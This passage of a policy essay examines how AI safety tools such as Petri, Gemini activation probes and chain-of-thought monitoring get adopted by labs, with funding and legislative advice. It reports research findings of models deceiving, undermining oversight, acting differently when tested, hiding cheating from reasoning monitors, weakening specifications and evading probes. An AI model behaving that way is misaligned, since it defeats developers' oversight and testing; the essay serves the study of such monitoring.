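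The games had a usable specification, since they checked for common types of error that mean much the same in any program, but they lacked most of the other features on the list. No outside company was waiting for the results. To use the games, a company would have had to convert its code into puzzles, attract enough players and trust that the puzzles did not expose anything secret. Nobody seems to have taken over maintaining them as a working verification service. The list predicts little adoption, and no company is publicly known to have made the games part of its development process.

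Both predictions were correct, but the test was easy because the two projects are extreme examples whose outcomes were already known. The list does worse on Vivaria and the successor to Auto GCAS, two projects from the earlier cases that are not in the table. Both had most of the features, yet METR replaced Vivaria, and no aircraft is publicly known to carry the Auto GCAS successor. A tool that does well on the list can therefore still lose to a rival, or meet a real need that is too small to justify the purchase.

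### How much thirteen cases can support

Nine of the thirteen rows have a definite mark for fit. Six of these nine are in routine use, and all five "present" marks are among those six. If the five marks were placed at random on the nine rows, all five would fall within the group of six in only 6 of the 126 possible arrangements, so chance would produce this pattern about one time in 21.

This result is weaker than it looks because the table has six columns, and any of them could have shown a pattern this strong by chance. If the columns were independent and equally likely to do so, the probability that at least one would show such a pattern would be about one in four. The marks also involve judgment. Apollo spent weeks moving its evaluations to Inspect, and a stricter reader might count that as poor fit. Changing that one mark raises the probability of a chance result in the fit column from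 one in 21 to about one in eight.

Hindsight probably influenced the marks too, because an awkward feature seems more important in a tool that failed than in one that succeeded. Adoption may also have produced some of the features. AbsInt began selling Astrée after Airbus had shown that it worked, so the tool gained a maintainer partly because it already had a customer. Users also ask for changes that make a tool fit their work better. Need at the start is less affected by this problem because it comes before the outcome, but it separated the groups less clearly.

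The choice of cases adds another bias. All thirteen left enough of a public record to study, but many academic prototypes left little more than a paper. Some of those prototypes may have disappeared despite having a user who needed them, a clear specification and a good fit. If so, these features predict success less well than the table suggests. The practitioner studies have the same weakness because they mostly cover people who stayed in the field.

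Secrecy could cause errors in the other direction. Defense agencies paid for five of the six tools or groups of tools at the bottom of the table, and a contractor may be using AGREE or NNV on a classified system. One such user would move a tool into the other group. GAO's 2013 review found little tracking, so even the sponsors may not know about such use.

Richardson's method would give a better answer. A researcher could list every assurance tool that an agency began funding in, say, 2014 and use the original proposals and contracts to record which of the six features each tool had. A second researcher, who had not seen those records, would then find out which tools still had users. The main drawback is the delay, since Richardson waited about ten years to see how the 1991 programs turned out. Agencies that have kept their proposals could begin now with programs that are already old enough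 to assess.

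## Getting alignment research tools used inside AI labs

Most alignment research tools are too new for a study of that kind. But Anthropic and Google have each described tools they use on their own models, and these accounts give a first indication of which predictors also apply to alignment tools. Anthropic audits new Claude models with Petri, which came out of a research fellowship. Google screens requests to Gemini with small classifiers called probes. Neither tool is known to have begun with a government grant, so they are better evidence of what labs want than of how publicly funded tools could reach labs.

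### Petri

Petri lets a researcher describe a situation in ordinary language and have AI models act it out. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a model that keeps a company's accounts will admit a mistake it made the day before. One model, the auditor, plays the company's staff and software in a long conversation with the model under test. Another, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other misaligned behavior. According to Anthropic, testing an idea this way takes "only minutes of hands-on effort." For the first release, Anthropic tried 111 such descriptions on 14 leading models and found behavior that included deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse.

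Anthropic developed Petri in its Fellows program, released it in October 2025, and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This routine use does not count as adoption because Anthropic ran the program that produced the tool. Use by outsiders does count, and Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* also mentions a collaboration with OpenAI.

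Google DeepMind's interpretability team also used Petri to study which training stage gives Gemini its safety properties. The team shortened the conversations to a single prompt and kept only scenarios that posed an alignment dilemma. Google's use of Petri is good evidence that the tool is useful, because a competitor has little reason to promote Anthropic's software and could have written its own. But this was a research study, and it does not show that Google runs Petri on every model. Petri has therefore reached at least step 4 on the scale of outcomes.

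The main problem in using Petri has been that models often recognize a test and may then behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more realistic simulations and 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0 came with an add-on called Dish, which runs the test with the real standing instructions and surrounding software that the model has in deployment. Version 3.0 also separated the auditor from the model under test so that users could adjust each independently. Anthropic was already using Petri before these changes, so they were not conditions for its first use.

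Anthropic then handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit founded by Inspect's creator, so that other companies would regard the results as neutral. AbsInt took over Astrée in a similar way, but it had paying customers. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who will pay for Petri's upkeep.

### Probes in Gemini

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The model computes them anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. Alain and Bengio introduced the simplest kind in 2016 to study what information a network holds at each layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team adapted the idea to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

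Earlier probes failed on long prompts, such as a question attached to an entire codebase. The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average. Suppose an attacker hides a 100-token request in a million tokens of harmless code, and that harmful tokens score 10 and harmless ones −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 that a harmless prompt would get. A probe that used the highest score would catch the request, but a single odd token among a million could set off a false alarm. One of the team's solutions was to average over ten tokens at a time and use the highest of those averages.

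| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring individual tokens | 0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The team could instead have trained an earlier design on long prompts. That worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

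The researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and nearly all users are harmless. False alarms on legitimate security questions counted for much less. They used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

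Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They thank a separate group of Google engineers for the deployment. The researchers therefore had colleagues who controlled the product, an advantage most outside tool builders lack.

The probes remain easy to fool. The team's selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The probes also detect only misuse by people, not a model deceiving its own developer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a similar probe that enforces one fixed policy on one model. The paper leaves open whether such probes would work on a model that tried to evade them.

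Probes came out of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, but they are used to screen requests, not to decide whether to release a model. DeepMind's study of Gemini's safety properties was also meant for a purpose other than release decisions. The team found that versions trained only on general text and example answers behaved much like the finished models in safety tests, so it plans to intervene at that stage of training in future. This could change how Google trains a model without determining whether Google releases it.

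### A hundred thousand alarms a day

Google's emphasis on false alarms makes sense at the scale of a public chatbot. Suppose a monitor checks ten million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it finds 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations but also raises about 100,000 false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, the company needs more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

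Now suppose a second, slower check examines every alarm. It dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the genuine ones.

| | Monitor alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 900 | 810 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 0.9% | 45% |
| Reviewers needed | About 1,050 | About 19 |

The second check makes human review practical, but it also dismisses 90 harmful conversations that the first monitor had caught. These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to mistake ordinary security questions for attacks, the second will dismiss fewer false alarms.

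A company could also block flagged conversations automatically, which would require no reviewers but would interrupt about 100,000 harmless conversations every day. A laboratory test with 1,000 harmless examples would produce only ten false alarms, which may be why a research prototype can look ready when it is not. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding requests, which would still mean 70,000 false alarms a day at this scale.

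### A finding adopted without a tool

Research can also influence a lab without the lab adopting any software. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehavior. In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this opportunity fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. For example, if developers penalize a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop cheating, or it might learn only to stop mentioning it.

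Google found evidence of the second effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. It had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the amount of cheating also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned cases grew about fourfold.

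In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating at about the same rate. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google may already have had that policy, so the run is evidence for the policy but may not be the reason Google adopted it.

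A lab can adopt such a finding quickly because it only has to refrain from doing something, but the benefit can disappear just as quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper. Even a well-built monitor that reads reasoning would have less to read in such a model.

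### How labs differ from aircraft makers

An F-16 stays in service for decades, so its collision-avoidance system could take a long time to develop and still be useful. AI developers may release new models every few weeks, so a tool that takes three months to adapt could miss several of them. A probe depends on the activations of one model and generally has to be retrained for the next, whereas Petri communicates in text and can test a new model as soon as a researcher has access to it. Maintenance therefore matters at least as much as it did for the earlier tools.

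Outsiders usually cannot see the activations of closed models such as Gemini and Claude. They can develop a probe on a model with public weights and publish the method, but a lab that wants to use it must train its own version. Kramár and colleagues include experiments on open models partly so that others can build on them. The research may therefore succeed even if no one inside a lab ever uses the original software.

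Labs also lack an agreed specification of aligned behavior. Everyone who uses Astrée accepts that dividing by zero is an error. In the Google DeepMind study, an automated rater determined when a model had made the "wrong" choice in a dilemma, and another lab might disagree with its ratings. Petri also relies on a judge model because there is no agreed specification. Tools for narrower problems are easier to check. Google was able to have security experts label requests as attacks or legitimate questions, although the two were sometimes hard to tell apart.

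An outside tool also competes with what a lab can build itself. Labs have skilled engineers, private data and full access to their models, and AI agents let them build tools with less effort. Google used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. This closed roughly half the gap between the starting design and the best performance the researchers thought possible. People still had to supervise the system closely. In a related task, for example, it found very long prompts that crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the missing responses as successes.

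AI coding agents can connect an outside tool to a lab's systems in less time, which should help adoption. But they can also help the lab write a replacement. As both tasks get easier, outside ideas may spread faster while fewer labs depend on outside software.

Fit, benefit and expert help therefore seem likely to matter in labs much as they did elsewhere. A settled specification matters more for narrow monitors than for broad audits, as Inspect's users had already shown. These are inferences from a few tools, two of which are described by the companies that own them.

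### Advice for tool builders

Builders should start with work that a lab already does. An alignment tool has an advantage if it accepts the lab's existing logs and runs in its existing software, as Petri can with Dish. SAW had a similar advantage at Amazon.

Tools built for labs' present needs may miss the most serious problems. Google's probes address a problem that its users cause today and that its policies already define. Labs are less familiar with models that hide their aims from their developers, and a lab that has never caught one may not ask for a tool to detect it. This objection to following demand is largely right. Auto GCAS and ACL2 offer a partial answer, because work on both began long before most of their eventual users wanted them. A small company that needs customers can seldom afford such early work, so much of the responsibility for paying for it falls on funders.

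False alarms deserve attention before extra features, as the Astrée and BAE cases both showed. A tool builder without access to a lab's traffic can at least report the tool's false alarm rate on a large, varied set of harmless conversations.

But Google's ten-to-one weighting would be a poor choice for some other uses. If an AI agent inside a lab were sabotaging safety research, missing it could do more harm than thousands of false alarms. A monitor for such sabotage might also have far less to check. At 10,000 agent tasks a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could review. So builders should let each user set the balance between false alarms and misses.

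Keeping a tool independent of any particular model also helps. A similar independence helped Amazon's SAW proofs keep working after most code changes, and Petri 3.0's separation of auditor and target serves the same purpose. But independence can be expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every conversation with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of running the service. Probes are cheap because they reuse one model's activations, which ties them to that model. A team that builds probes should automate their retraining and report how long it takes when publishing results.

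Researchers who discover something useful should also describe it so that a lab can act on it without installing their software. For example, they can explain Google's experience with written reasoning in one sentence, and a lab can apply it by changing how it trains models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab follows such advice, though, because a quiet change in training leaves no public traces like the bug reports that users of open-source tools sometimes file.

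### Advice for funders

Funders could pay for experts to work alongside a lab's engineers, as Galois's staff did with Amazon's. Some outside researchers already work with AI developers in similar ways. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), on why training makes some of a model's traits more common, has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo has also announced a pilot with OpenAI toward "embedded evaluations."

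Working closely with a lab can compromise an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator that needs the lab's permission to continue its research may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Public funding can remove the financial tie, but the lab still controls access unless a contract or law guarantees that access. Before they pay for the work, funders could ask for a right to publish the results.

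They should also arrange for maintenance, like AbsInt's for Astrée, before the research money runs out. Maintenance alone is not enough, as Dioptra shows. A funder could make part of the money depend on repeated outside use. That rule would favor popular tools over important ones, so the funder would need to make exceptions for tools that address problems labs do not yet recognize. It would also need to accept confidential evidence, because some users cannot be named for security reasons.

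Those exceptions need their own budget. A tool for detecting deceptive models may have no customer for years, so a funder could judge it by whether it finds deception that researchers have trained into test models. Richardson's diamond project shows the risk of this approach, because it met its technical goals and still found no buyer. But a funder who always waited for demand would have no tool ready if a serious incident suddenly made labs want one.

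A funder should ask whether labs are likely to build the same tool within a year or two. Britain's ARIA cancelled part of its Safeguarded AI program for this reason. A public version can still be worth paying for if outsiders need it. METR, Apollo and CAISI can all run Inspect, but they could not rely on a company's private test software to judge that company's models.

### Demand created by law

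Governments could also increase demand by requiring labs to test their models. On July 23, 2026, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As introduced, it would also have taken precedence over new state laws on such audits, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

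As of December 4, none of the three major AI proposals had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

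Some developers support rules of this kind. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each leading developer engage at least one independent evaluator to review its tests and risk reports. The Decoder adds that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

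Evaluators would probably be the first new customers under such laws. They would need tools that work on several companies' models and give comparable results, so Inspect and Petri would suit them better than a probe built for one model. Labs might then run the same tools to learn in advance what an evaluator would find. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers," according to Capitol Releases.

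A legal requirement does not guarantee a market, as the makers of Orange Book systems discovered. Proof replaced other work at Airbus, but an audit that only added a report would save a lab nothing. The lab would then have reason to choose the cheapest tool that satisfied the rule. Liability might create stronger demand, because the SAFE AI Act would expose AI developers to the kind of risk that chip makers faced after the Pentium recall.

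Regulators also need enough staff and software to carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this objection to a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate leading models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would depend on the agency's capacity to keep up. Amodei's waiting period would give evaluators more time with each major advance, though not with every release. Faster tools would also help CAISI finish on time, so a government that passes such a law has a direct interest in paying for them.

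### Safeguarded AI

The Safeguarded AI program at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a current test of public funding. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Part of the plan was to fund specialized AI systems that could use the program's verification tools.

ARIA cancelled that part in 2025. David Dalrymple, who directed the program, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities. He already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding. When a colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately, ARIA's leadership agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to its open-source verification tools, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's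 revised plan from May 2026. Many DARPA programs also let a manager cut work, but few of the earlier cases include such a quick response to what companies were doing.

The toolkit is meant to let groups of AI agents write specifications and proofs while people review the important assumptions. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because such software has clearer requirements than aligned behavior does. As a result, the program's early results will concern the safety of software that AI helps to write more than the AI's goals.

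Dalrymple expected AI labs to use the toolkit because they want hard tasks for training new models. A proof checker gives a clear signal of success, and a model cannot pass by getting only the tested cases right, though it could still weaken the specification, as the agents working on xv6 sometimes did. Labs would benefit from these tasks, but a lab could train a model on ARIA's examples and never use the toolkit to check its own systems, which would do little for the assurance of its products.

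It is also uncertain whether ARIA's tools will fit with those the labs already use. ARIA wants to store programs and proofs as structured data instead of text files, and to build a common mathematical language for many kinds of system. Ammann treats AI agents as the main users, and a new notation may be less of an obstacle for them than it was for BAE's engineers. But today's models have learned mostly from text in existing languages, so a new system would have to improve on tools such as Lean by enough to justify switching.

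The call for applications remains open, although ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the agency expects to fund only a few projects and may make no awards in some rounds. The program is due to end in late 2027. Ammann lists how the toolkit will be maintained, documented and governed after that among the questions still to settle, and there is about a year left to find someone to take it over permanently. If a company were still using the toolkit to verify its own software in 2028, at its own expense, that would be the first strong evidence that the program had produced more than another demonstration.
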